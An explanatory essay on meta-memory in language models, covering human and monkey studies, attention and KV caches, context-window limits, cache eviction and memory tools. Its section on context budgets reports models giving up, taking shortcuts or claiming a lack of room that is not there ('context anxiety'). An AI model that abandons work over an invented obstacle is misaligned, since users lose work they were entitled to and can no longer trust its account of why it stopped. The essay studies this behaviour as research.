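# Do Language Models Know What Their Memories Are Worth? Meta-memory, Context and Memory Tools

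## What meta-memory is and how it could be tested in a language model

Meta-memory is monitoring one's own memory (what it holds, how reliable it is and what it is worth) and using this to control what one studies, keeps or looks up. Psychologists have run experiments on it in people since the 1960s and in other animals since the 1990s. More recently, researchers have begun to study it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Many of these systems can save notes in one conversation and read them in the next, and they write fluently about their memories. A model might write that it will remember a detail, that one fact matters more than another, or that an exchange meant a great deal to it. People write such sentences too, and the training text is full of them, so we can't tell from the sentences alone whether anything in the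 model's memory or computation corresponds to them.

### What "most important memory" could mean

Suppose a user mentions that her daughter is allergic to peanuts, and the model saves this in a note. Months later, she asks what the model remembers about her, and it writes that the allergy is its most important memory.

A model's statement that a memory is valuable could be a claim about influence, meaning how much the model's output changes when someone removes the memory and holds everything else fixed. Anyone who runs the system can check this by sending the same requests with and without the memory. The statement could also be a claim about usefulness, meaning that later tasks go better because the memory was available. Checking that takes longer because it depends on what the user asks later. Or the model might mean, if it means anything, that the memory has personal worth to it, as an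 old letter might have to a person.

A memory can easily rank high on one of these and low on another. A note that the user prefers British spelling affects nearly every answer, but losing it would matter little. The allergy note may have no effect for a year and then matter enormously when the user asks for a birthday cake recipe. A false note can have a lot of influence and make every task go worse. The owner of the letter may never reread it.

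Unlike the others, personal worth has no agreed measurement to check a claim against. Researchers could test whether a model gives something up to keep a memory, and if it did so consistently, that would be decent evidence of a preference. It would still be unclear whether losing the memory would matter to the model in any further sense.

### Meta-memory in people

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) set out a framework that many later studies build on. They split thinking into two levels. At the object level a person learns and retrieves things, and at the meta-level the person keeps a running model of how that is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow in the other direction. A student who keeps studying a word because she judges that she hasn't learned it yet is doing both.

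Monitoring and control can occur separately. Nelson and Narens describe a mechanism that acts without feedback, and a "spylike" one that has information about the system but no power over it. In software, a program that saves every sentence containing the word "allergy" is an example of the first, because it controls a memory without monitoring anything. A model would be an example of the second if it commented perceptively on its notes while another program decided which ones to keep.

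This literature relies mainly on two kinds of judgement. A feeling of knowing is a judgement, made before answering, of whether one can produce or recognise the answer. Nelson and Narens reserve the term for items that the person can't currently recall. A judgement of learning is a prediction, made during or after study, of whether an item will be remembered later. The two don't correlate highly, which is a reason not to treat meta-memory as a single skill that a person or model either has or lacks.

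In experiments published in 1965, the psychologist Hart found that people who fail to recall an answer can still judge, better than chance, whether they would recognise it. Hart thought that people have an internal monitor that directly detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which shows what files are there without anyone having to open them, and argues that people have no such directory. On his account, they try to retrieve the answer and use how much comes to mind, and how easily, to infer whether they would recognise it.

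His first experiment makes the case well. Thirty students at the University of Haifa memorised strings of four consonants, each on screen for one second. After 18 seconds of distraction they reported whatever letters they could, earning a point for each correct letter and nothing if any letter was wrong. Then they rated from 0 to 100 their chances of picking out the string among eight. The average rating was 17.9 when they had reported no letters, 40.1 after two letters and 87.6 after four. Wrong letters pushed the ratings up as well: with the number of correct letters held constant, more wrong letters went with higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons, even though they generally went with worse recognition. On two occasions a student reported, letter for letter, the string from the trial before. The average rating for those two was 90. (Telling where a remembered item came from is a separate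 ability, source monitoring, and it had failed here while confidence stayed high.)

People's feelings of knowing are usually right because what comes to mind is usually right. Of all the letters that the students reported, 88.8% were correct, so someone who just counted the letters each student reported would predict recognition rather well. Koriat concludes that a correlation between judgement and performance reflects the quality of the memory more than the quality of the monitoring. In an earlier study he had included many items on which people tended to prefer the wrong answer, and on those items the correlation between confidence and accuracy was negative. A follow-up, *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, found that with general-knowledge questions too, the feeling rises with how readily a question brings answers to mind, regardless of whether people then recognise the right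 one.

Human meta-memory is useful even though it is partly indirect. It would therefore be unfair to require a language model to read its memory contents directly, since people would fail that standard.

People's judgements of their own memory can also be badly wrong. Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a coming test, and the students then recalled 49% of the items. In early experiments, Nelson and Narens found people who gave nearly the same answers when asked to compare items again, but whose judgements barely predicted which items they would recognise. They called this a fun-house mirror, because the image is stable but false, and eventually attributed it to items that had never properly entered long-term memory. If a language model ranks its notes in the same order every time, that shows that its judgements are consistent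 but not whether they are accurate.

Another source of error looks especially relevant to language models. Just after studying an item, a person still holds it in short-term memory and may mistake that for having learned it. Nelson and Narens suggest that the person's judgement predicts later memory better after a short delay, and they report preliminary results that agree. A language model is in a similar position when it generates a promise to remember a detail, because the detail is still in its context.

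Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people can also be confident but wrong about why they did something. A shopper may explain what she liked about one jar of jam when she actually chose it because of its place on the shelf. She has come up with a plausible theory of her choice and mistaken it for a memory of choosing. Nelson and Narens accept that introspection distorts, so they treat people's reports as data to be explained, much as a student of optics examines a telescope to learn both what it shows and how it distorts the image. They also think Nisbett and Wilson underplayed the fact that people act on their introspections even when these are false. The students who recalled 49% had stopped studying because they felt ready. Similarly, if a program deletes the notes a model rates lowest, the ratings have consequences even if they are inaccurate.

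### Asking without words

Monkeys can't describe their memories, so researchers have had to infer from behavior whether monkeys know what they remember. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, showed two monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take or decline a memory test they had not yet seen. If they declined, they got a less attractive food. On other trials they had to take the test, which gave a baseline. A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should decline when it has forgotten, and should therefore do better on tests it chose than on tests it had to take. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, reports that Hampton's monkeys declined tests after long delays and maintained their accuracy even at those delays when they had the option to decline.

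A sceptic could object that the monkeys may have learned that long waits go with failed tests, and an observer timing the waits could predict failure in the same way. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) addresses this kind of objection by separating public mechanisms, which rely on information that any observer could use, from private ones, which rely on information that only the animal has. In the first study of this type, a dolphin could decline to classify a tone, and it declined most when the tone was close to the boundary between the two categories. But the pitch of the tone was itself a cue to difficulty. An animal might also notice its own hesitation, or press the "decline" paddle simply because no other response came quickly. Hampton argues that researchers can infer introspection in animals only by excluding these alternatives one at a time.

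For rhesus monkeys that work has gone fairly well. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) addressed the criticism that trained animals merely learn which trials are hard. They tested whether the behaviour carries over to new kinds of trial. I think a fair sceptic would find the trials on which the experimenter shows no image the most telling.

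The wait and the choice are the same on these trials, and only the memory is missing. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that rhesus monkeys tend to decline the test on such trials. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, extended the finding from single images to sequences. Monkeys declined more often when two events had been close together in a list, and they also made more mistakes about the order of those events.

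*Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) describes limits to this ability. Brown capuchin monkeys show it much less than rhesus monkeys do. Rhesus monkeys also have illusions. High-contrast pictures made them more confident but no more accurate, so their confidence and their choices have at least partly different causes. Marc Hauser of Harvard told Times Higher Education that the 2001 study was an important advance, but he was cautious about what the monkeys experience. The same caution applies to personal worth in a language model.

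### Where a model can hold information

A language model can draw on information from three places. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold its general knowledge. Its context window is the text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once when producing its next output. A memory store is a set of files, notes or database entries outside the model. Its contents affect an answer only when a program, or the model itself using a memory tool, puts them back into the context window.

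"I remember" therefore covers different situations. A model that judges whether it knows the capital of Mongolia is in roughly the same position as Hart's participants, because the answer, if there is one, is stored in the weights, where nobody can simply look it up. A model that reads a saved note about peanuts is closer to a person consulting written notes.

### Four tests

Researchers have not agreed on what would count as metacognition in a language model. Liu, Gani and colleagues' *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds no clear definition and notes that many studies use the word when a model is simply made to reflect on its output and revise it. Oh and Gobet's *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) turns Nelson and Narens's framework into algorithms for language models but does not test them empirically.

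A model's own descriptions are a poor place to start. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports", because they have absorbed so much introspective writing that they can produce a convincing specimen for any occasion. He borrows from the animal researchers and has models make choices instead. But statements about memory are the subject here, so they need tests of their own. Four seem reasonable:

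1. Accuracy: the report agrees with a measurement of the thing it describes.

2. Change: the report changes when the memory changes and the wording of the question does not.

3. Outside reader: the report beats the guess of another reader who has the same text.

4. Causal route: a causal route leads from the internal state to the report.

The test of accuracy depends on which kind of importance the model means. If it says that the allergy note influences it more than the spelling note, then deleting the allergy note should change its answers more. If it means that the allergy note will be more useful, that has to be measured on later tasks. Personal worth can't be measured, so a claim about it can't pass or fail. Accuracy is also limited evidence of meta-memory, because a model that always calls medical facts important will often be right, for the same reason that counting letters worked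 for Koriat's students.

The change test is the language-model version of the trial with no image. An experimenter can swap the allergy note for a trivial one, ask the same question in the same words, and see whether the model still calls the memory precious. If it does, the report had little to do with the memory. This test is much easier to run on models than on people, because experimenters can run a model twice from an identical starting point but can't make a student forget one word and nothing else.

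The most demanding requirement is that a model's report of how much a note matters be caused by the internal state that controls the note's effect on its behaviour. Training might teach a model to act on allergy warnings and, separately, to call allergies important. Its reports would then match its behaviour, and change whenever the notes changed, without drawing on that internal state. To rule this out, researchers have to alter the state directly and check whether the report changes with it.

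These tests can separate three ways a report might arise. Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same text would lack. Inference from cues is drawing a conclusion about oneself from evidence, such as the topic of a note or how often it has come up. Confabulation is producing a sincere-sounding report without access to what it describes. A confabulated report may be true by luck, so one right answer doesn't rule out confabulation, nor does one wrong answer establish it. Failing the change test is much better evidence of confabulation.

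The first two overlap more than their labels suggest. Koriat denies that people have privileged access to an internal monitor, but his students were inferring from letters that had come to their own minds, which nobody else could have used until the students reported them. The students therefore had private evidence about their memory store, even though they couldn't observe it directly. A model might similarly have an internal signal that correlates with a note's influence, and infer from it, imperfectly, how much the note matters. That would be a worthwhile result, and it would count as privileged access in the sense used here.

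### What another reader can see

Two examples in Hampton's 2009 paper explain the outside-reader test. In the first, a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. To answer, you search your memory, which the colleague can't do for you. In the second, a friend asks whether you could answer a psychology question from his six-year-old. You say yes, and you're probably right, but your friend could have predicted that about as well from your training and the child's age. Both answers are accurate, but only the one about Skinner depends on looking inward.

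Text in a context window puts the model in the friend's situation. Anyone who sees the two notes, one about a peanut allergy and one about British spelling, will say that the allergy matters more, and so will a different language model. When the model the notes belong to gives the same answer, it may be using information about its own internal state or just reading the notes as anyone else would, and we can't tell which from the answer. Cues that the model creates as it writes have the same problem. If it has already mentioned peanuts four times in a conversation, it can infer that the note is affecting it, but so can anyone who reads the transcript.

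The text of a note doesn't show how much the note influences the model. Two notes may look equally important, but the model may follow one closely and neglect the other. A model with some access to its own processing could judge their influence better than a reader who sees only the text. Tests should therefore use notes that look alike but differ in measured influence.

The result depends heavily on the choice of the other reader, because a weak one is easy to beat. A good one would be a capable model of another kind, perhaps given examples of how the first model has treated other notes, since an attentive outsider could learn that much. A second copy of the same model would be unsuitable because it runs the same computation over the same text and would share whatever access the first copy has.

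The comparison with an outside reader matters less if the question is usefulness. Someone deciding whether to let a model prune its own notes wants it to keep the right ones, and it may do that well enough even if it ranks them no better than a careful outside reader would.

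## What a model can recall from its context window

The simplest kind of remembering requires no saved notes. For example, a user mentions at the start of a conversation that her daughter is allergic to peanuts. Forty messages later, she asks what her daughter is allergic to, and the model answers correctly.

### From the question to the answer

Between messages, the model does nothing. When the user sends her question, the application sends the model the whole conversation again, with the question at the end. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding program, that every earlier message counts toward their usage limits again on each turn.

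A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. The pieces can be odd, as when GPT-4o splits 0.1875 into "0", ".", "187" and "5" (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025, *Robustness is Important*).

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. For this the model computes three more vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every earlier one, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into the result. In symbols:

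$$\text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *q* is the current query, *k* and *v* are the keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The product of *q* and *k* is large when they point the same way. Dividing by the square root of *d* stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many entries. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

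A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the conversation grows. The software that runs the model therefore stores them in the KV cache and reuses them. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) note in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* that standard software can reuse the cache only up to the first change in the text. If someone edits the third message, the model has to process everything after it again, including text that didn't change.

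A real model runs many of these operations, called heads, side by side in each layer. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes a type that matters for recall, the induction head. It finds an earlier stretch of text that matches the current one and copies what came next. Once the model has written "your daughter is allergic to", an induction head could match those words to the user's original sentence and copy "peanuts". The model then picks its next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

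### A three-token example

Suppose the context holds only three tokens: "peanuts", "daughter" and "British", the last from a remark about spelling. Their keys are (2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The allergy question has the query (2, 2, 0, 0), and a question about how to spell "colour" has the query (0, 0, 2, 2). Since *d* is 4, the model divides each dot product of a query and a key by √*d*, or 2.

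| Token | Score, allergy question | Weight | Score, spelling question | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peanuts | 3 | 0.705 | 0 | 0.090 |
| daughter | 2 | 0.259 | 1 | 0.245 |
| British | 0 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.665 |

If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the allergy question produces the mixture (0.74, 0.29), which is mostly the value for "peanuts". With the spelling question, the weight on "peanuts" drops from 0.705 to 0.090, although the cache is the same.

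Attention does not store a rating of how much each item matters. The cache holds keys and values, and the model computes attention weights only when it compares a query with the keys. A key that matched almost every query would act a little like a rating. The opening tokens of a text do receive a lot of attention almost regardless of the query, but this happens even when they contain nothing of interest. The keys and values might also carry information from which a model could work out what matters. The attention formula doesn't show whether they do, so finding out requires examining the internals of actual models.

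When the user asks which memory is most important, the model computes attention queries and weights for that question and may well answer "the peanut allergy". When she later asks for a cake recipe, the model computes new queries against the same keys and values as before, and its earlier answer counts only as more text in the conversation.

### Cut off at the limit

The allergy may no longer be in the text that the application sends. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that messages and answers accumulate until they fill the window, which normally holds 200,000 tokens for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Some chat applications then drop the oldest messages ("first in, first out"). Anthropic's programming interface used to cut text silently too, but since Claude Sonnet 3.7 it has returned an error instead. Devoto and colleagues used a harness, the program that feeds an AI agent its inputs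 and carries out its actions, that removed the oldest events and tried again when a request was too long. Rules like these remove text by age alone, so the allergy would be among the first things to go because the user mentioned it at the very start.

The working limit of a context window can be far below the advertised one. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models a default budget of 272,000 tokens, although their windows hold 1,050,000. OpenAI charges more for the entire request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, so how much a model can recall may depend on the user's budget.

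If the application leaves no marker where it cut the text, the model receives the same input as if the user had never mentioned the allergy, so it cannot tell the two cases apart by introspection. At best, it can write that it finds no mention of an allergy, which is true in both cases.

Some text disappears from the context window even when there is room for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Context windows* describes how Anthropic's software strips this reasoning from earlier turns once the user sends a new message. If the user asks why the model called the allergy important, and the reasoning behind that answer is gone, the model has to explain itself from the visible conversation, as any other reader would.

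### Position

A model can have trouble using text that is still in its context window because of where the text sits. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023), which, according to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), found that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from the ends.

More recent results are mixed. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius had models predict a number from a list of worked examples whose order carried no information. In Llama-3-8B, the first and last examples received more attention than those in the middle. In one set of tests on GPT-4o-mini, reversing the order of the examples changed the average error by 34% with ten examples and by about 10% with 500. Both models are small by current standards. Cao and colleagues found no position effect when GPT-4.1 had to recognise words from lists of 12,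 but it got every word right, so the task was too easy to reveal one.

*ProactBench* (2026) tested 16 newer models on about 2,975 occasions when a good response depended on something from earlier in the conversation. For 15 of them, the number of turns since the detail came up did not predict failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more often as that number grew, but the effect was smaller than the gap between small and frontier models, which was over 30 percentage points.

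The 2023 curve may not describe current models, but *ProactBench* isn't strong evidence against it, because it measures distance in turns, and a detail from twenty turns ago may be only a few thousand tokens back. Recalling a fact from the middle of a nearly full million-token window is much harder. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, whose code examples use Claude Opus 5.5, still advises users to put long documents above their question, and claims that this helps all of Anthropic's models.

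### Length and competition

Because the weights add up to 1, any other token that matches the query takes attention away from the allergy, and tokens with higher scores take more. In the three-token example, a thousand extra tokens with a score of −6 would lower the weight on "peanuts" only from 0.705 to 0.649. One extra token with the same score as "peanuts" would lower it to 0.414.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether models behave this way. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu surrounded the sentence with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or other sentences of the same form, each using a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. With neutral filler, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 stayed between 96% and 100% accurate up to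 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

This result is weaker evidence of a memory failure than it looks, because some of the competing sentences gave the river a different code and nothing in the context marked one code as the right one. Even a person with perfect recall would have had to guess. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, where Liu could separate the two cases, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no sentence contradicted the original and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little harm to accuracy on this task and that contradictions do a great deal. It offers little support for the idea that sentences interfere with recall of one another merely because they look alike.

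The measurements of attention are more informative. For each trial, Liu recorded how much attention the original sentence received from the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across 126,473 trials on five models, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer fell, while length explained 2% to 8%. On one model, accuracy held up until the sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then dropped steeply. Liu did not change the attention directly, so these results show only a correlation. The five models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

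Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a fairer test of competition, because each of their questions had a right answer. The model read a list of 980 pairs, each made up of an invented object and an invented location, and then judged whether test pairs had been on it. Half of the test pairs recombined an object and a location that had both appeared on the list, but never together. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 16.9% of these recombined pairs when each object had one location, and 52.5% when each had twenty. The share of real pairs it correctly accepted rose slightly, from 97.0% to 98.8%.

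Wrong acceptances also rose as the test went on and the context grew, from 12.7% in the first stretch of questions to 64.9% in the last, while hits again stayed near the maximum. The growing context also contained all the earlier test questions, with their false pairs, so length may not have been the cause. The model's characteristic error here was to recognise something it had never read. If a user has a daughter with a peanut allergy and a son with a cat allergy, the comparable mistake is to agree that the son is allergic to peanuts. For meta-memory, this may be worse than forgetting, because a confident "yes" gives no sign of a gap.

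Newer models also fail when the number of candidates gets large enough. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) placed documents in Gemini 3 Flash's context window and asked it to name the ones that answered a query. Its first choice was right 95.0% of the time with 500 documents and 16.2% with 10,000. Adding documents increases both the amount of text and the number of candidates, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop, though in practice the two usually grow together.

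### Cache eviction

The KV cache grows with every token and takes up a lot of a chip's memory, so some systems delete, or evict, part of it during the conversation. The corresponding words may still be on the user's screen, but the model can no longer attend to them.

H2O, a method from 2023, adds up the attention each token has received so far. It keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with the most recent ones, and deletes the rest. StreamingLLM, from the same year, keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. Attention weights must sum to one, and models learn to put much of the weight that isn't needed elsewhere on the first few tokens, so deleting these can ruin the output even if their content is trivial.

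StreamingLLM drops the allergy as soon as the recent window moves past it. H2O might keep it if earlier questions drew on it. But accumulated attention measures how much a token has been used, and the allergy matters for a question the user hasn't asked yet. H2O would probably keep the remark about British spelling longer, because it affects every answer.

Both methods rank tokens by a kind of importance, but neither uses the model's own statements about what is important. H2O keeps a running score for each token, which ordinary attention doesn't, but the score is stored in the software around the model, and the model can't read it. If a model writes that it will never forget the peanut allergy, StreamingLLM still evicts the tokens that mention the allergy at the usual time. With H2O, the statement might make those tokens slightly more likely to be kept, since the model probably attends to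 "peanuts" while writing about peanuts. Writing that the allergy doesn't matter would presumably have about the same effect.

Eviction could take the model's judgement into account. Devoto and colleagues describe SideQuest, a method that gives the model a side task of reasoning about which parts of the cache to remove. In such a system, the model's view of what matters would affect what it can recall, whether or not that view is accurate.

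Evicting a token such as "peanuts" may not remove every trace of it, because the model computed the keys and values of later tokens while "peanuts" was still available. Devoto and colleagues built a prototype that keeps these later entries after an edit instead of recomputing them. It cut the computation needed to read each prompt by 4% to 15%, with no measurable change in accuracy, but they tried it on only one model.

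Removing text can also impair a model's recall of the text that remains. In another of Liu's tests, leaving neutral filler visible at 32,000 tokens did not reduce the Qwen model's recall, but hiding the same filler from attention, while keeping the position numbers of all other tokens unchanged, reduced it by 46 percentage points. Liu's explanation is that training never includes such long gaps between positions. Anyone who suppresses parts of the cache to measure their influence has to allow for both problems.

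### What a model knows about its own window

Models are not very good at judging how full their context window is without help, although this is probably one of the easiest questions in meta-memory because it has an exact numerical answer. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave three models prompts of different lengths and asked them to estimate the number of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. Inserting token counts into the text improved the estimates, especially when a count appeared near the point where the model had to answer. However, a model that reads a count is using information available to any reader rather than inspecting its own memory.

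Some developers give the model its token counts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive their total token budget at the start of a conversation, and the number of tokens used and left after each tool call. Anthropic compares a model without this information to a contestant on a cooking show who has no clock.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to treat its context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It underestimated how many tokens remained, but gave very precise estimates. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called this "context anxiety". The name has stuck, though it refers to the behaviour, and nobody has measured a feeling behind it.

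Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour in *Lost in Context* using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The shortest solution for 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, which by their account fits within the limits of all six models they tested. A panel of other language models checked each attempt for statements that the task was too long to complete. Such statements appeared in 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failed attempts and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had complained about. After allowing for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in attempts that contained such a statement. When asked afterwards how many tokens they had used, models that had made such a statement overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%.

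Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate what the task requires. That may be right, but people who don't want to write out 4,095 moves also tend to say there isn't room. A model might stop for some other reason and say the same thing because such remarks usually accompany stopping. The remark would then be a confabulation, and the high estimate the model gives afterwards might just be consistent with it.

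Their training experiment offers some evidence on this but doesn't settle it. They trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no statements about limited space, and its success rate with five disks rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a difference of two puzzles out of thirty. When they trained a second copy on all correct solutions, including those with such statements, its success rate was only 46.7%. Training on these statements, or on the kind of reasoning that accompanies them, seems to lower performance.

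Cognition's workaround is more direct evidence that the apparent budget affects behaviour. Its engineers switched on a version of Sonnet 4.5 with a 1-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. This raised the apparent limit fivefold without changing the real one. Cognition says the model then stopped taking shortcuts, but published no figures. This is close to the change test, applied to behaviour instead of a report.

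Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour had disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes it as a rare problem in a later model. In very long sessions, that model may suggest starting a new session or trim its own work. The most common trigger is a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic now advises developers to avoid showing a countdown where possible, and otherwise to reassure the model that it has ample context left.

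Devoto and colleagues warned four recent models when their context really was close to a 64,000-token limit. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly replaced part of their history with a summary and carried on. Claude Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer. Finishing early was a response to a real shortage, but it may still have been a poor choice, since at small budgets Opus 5.5 scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness summarised the history automatically.

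## How saved notes, summaries and memory tools change what a model recalls

When the user closes the conversation, her remark about the peanut allergy is no longer in any context window. If she starts a new conversation and asks for a birthday cake recipe, the model can account for the allergy only if something outside the model saved a record of it and adds that record to the new context.

### From a remark to a recipe

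Six steps have to work for the allergy to affect the recipe. The model, or some other program, has to decide the allergy is worth keeping, write it down and store it somewhere that lasts. Later it has to find the note and put it in the context window, and the model then has to use it. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the allergy would affect the recipe about 74% of the time.

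Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a setup in which Claude keeps its own notes. When a user mentions their daughter's peanut allergy, Claude might output a request to create a file called family.txt containing "daughter allergic to peanuts". Claude can't write to a disk, so the developer's application carries out the request and reports success or an error in the conversation. In the next conversation, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction for Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else. Claude requests a list of files, then the contents of those that look relevant. Once the application returns the contents of family.txt, the note is ordinary text in the context window, and Claude can overlook it for the same reasons it can overlook any other text there.

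Small choices in the software can break this chain. The file list shows only names and sizes, so Claude might never open an allergy note it saved in misc.txt. The viewing command cuts off files after 16,000 characters unless Claude asks for the rest. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it keeps for itself, whichever comes first. Anthropic also advises developers to delete memory files that Claude hasn't opened in a long time. That makes sense for a finished project, but the user may not need the allergy note for a year. Cache eviction based on past attention can also discard information before it is needed.

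### Who decides what to keep

The idea of a model managing its own memory in tiers goes back to MemGPT, a 2023 system that *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) describes as a hierarchy in the style of an operating system. An operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk as programs need it. In MemGPT, the language model itself moves information between the context window, which serves as the fast memory, and an outside store, which serves as the disk.

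Current systems mix several designs:

| Design | Who selects | When | What reaches the model later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes through a memory tool | The model | During the conversation | The files it asks to read |
| Background summary | A separate process | During or after conversations | The latest summary |
| Search over past conversations | Nobody, until a search runs | When the model needs something | The passages that match |
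| Compaction | The model that writes the summary | When the context gets long | The summary, sometimes with recent messages |

The Claude app now saves individual topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Its older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, rewrites one summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Claude can also search paying users' old conversations. An earlier version of its memory relied on search alone. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one for searching past conversations and another for fetching recent ones. He liked that each search showed up in the chat, so he could see when Claude was using past conversations.

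ChatGPT draws on more sources, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The newer version of its memory continually updates a broad summary, while the older one keeps an explicit list of items. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when this seems likely to improve a response. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

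Google's Gemini also keeps information about users between conversations. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) infer from instructions extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that the application usually puts a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The model then doesn't have to retrieve memories, but it reads every one, whether or not it is relevant.

Selection can go against what a user would expect. By default, the Claude app doesn't save topics such as the user's health, and a daughter's peanut allergy may well count. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, the app shows a notice that lets the user change the setting. Some information, such as government ID numbers, it never saves, even on request. A missing memory therefore tells us little about how important the model thought it was. (Other systems do have a model rate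 each memory's importance and use the ratings to choose what to keep.)

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that memory helps. In a 2025 internal test on multi-step search tasks, Anthropic found that automatically clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and that adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. By OpenAI's own figures, given in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, which would still leave it failing on roughly one fact in six.

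### A retrieved fact can still go unused

Mishra and Mishra tested memory by what an agent does with it. In one kind of task, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. They may change the amount in a later session. Later still, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it refunds the right amount. A program checked beforehand that the agent couldn't find the amount anywhere except in its memory.

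They compared several designs. One gave the agent full transcripts of the earlier sessions, one a summary that a language model rewrote after every session, and one a store of facts in which new values replaced old ones. Another used embedding search, which turns each piece of text into a vector and returns the memories whose vectors *m* point in nearly the same direction as the vector *q* of the current request:

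$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

The designs differed most when a fact had changed. The ranges below cover three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) and three kinds of work (customer support, IT operations and personal assistance).

| Memory | Success when the fact had changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0–5% |
| Embedding search | 30–95% |
| Fact store | 70–100% |
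| Rewritten summary | 80–100% |
| Full transcripts | 100% |

Full transcripts did best here but were expensive. On the simplest customer-support tasks, they cost 2.7 times as much per session as no memory.

In a pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, embedding search retrieved the latest value in 55 test sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call this ignoring a memory. I think that is too harsh, because the search often returned the old value as well, with no date on either, and a person couldn't have told which was current. In the failed sessions, the agent averaged the two values, asked which was right or chose the old one. When it had full transcripts in order, it succeeded on 95% to 100% of these tasks. The count of 25 failures may also be slightly high, because a human who checked 100 sessions disagreed with the scoring program on seven, and each time the program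 had missed a use of the memory.

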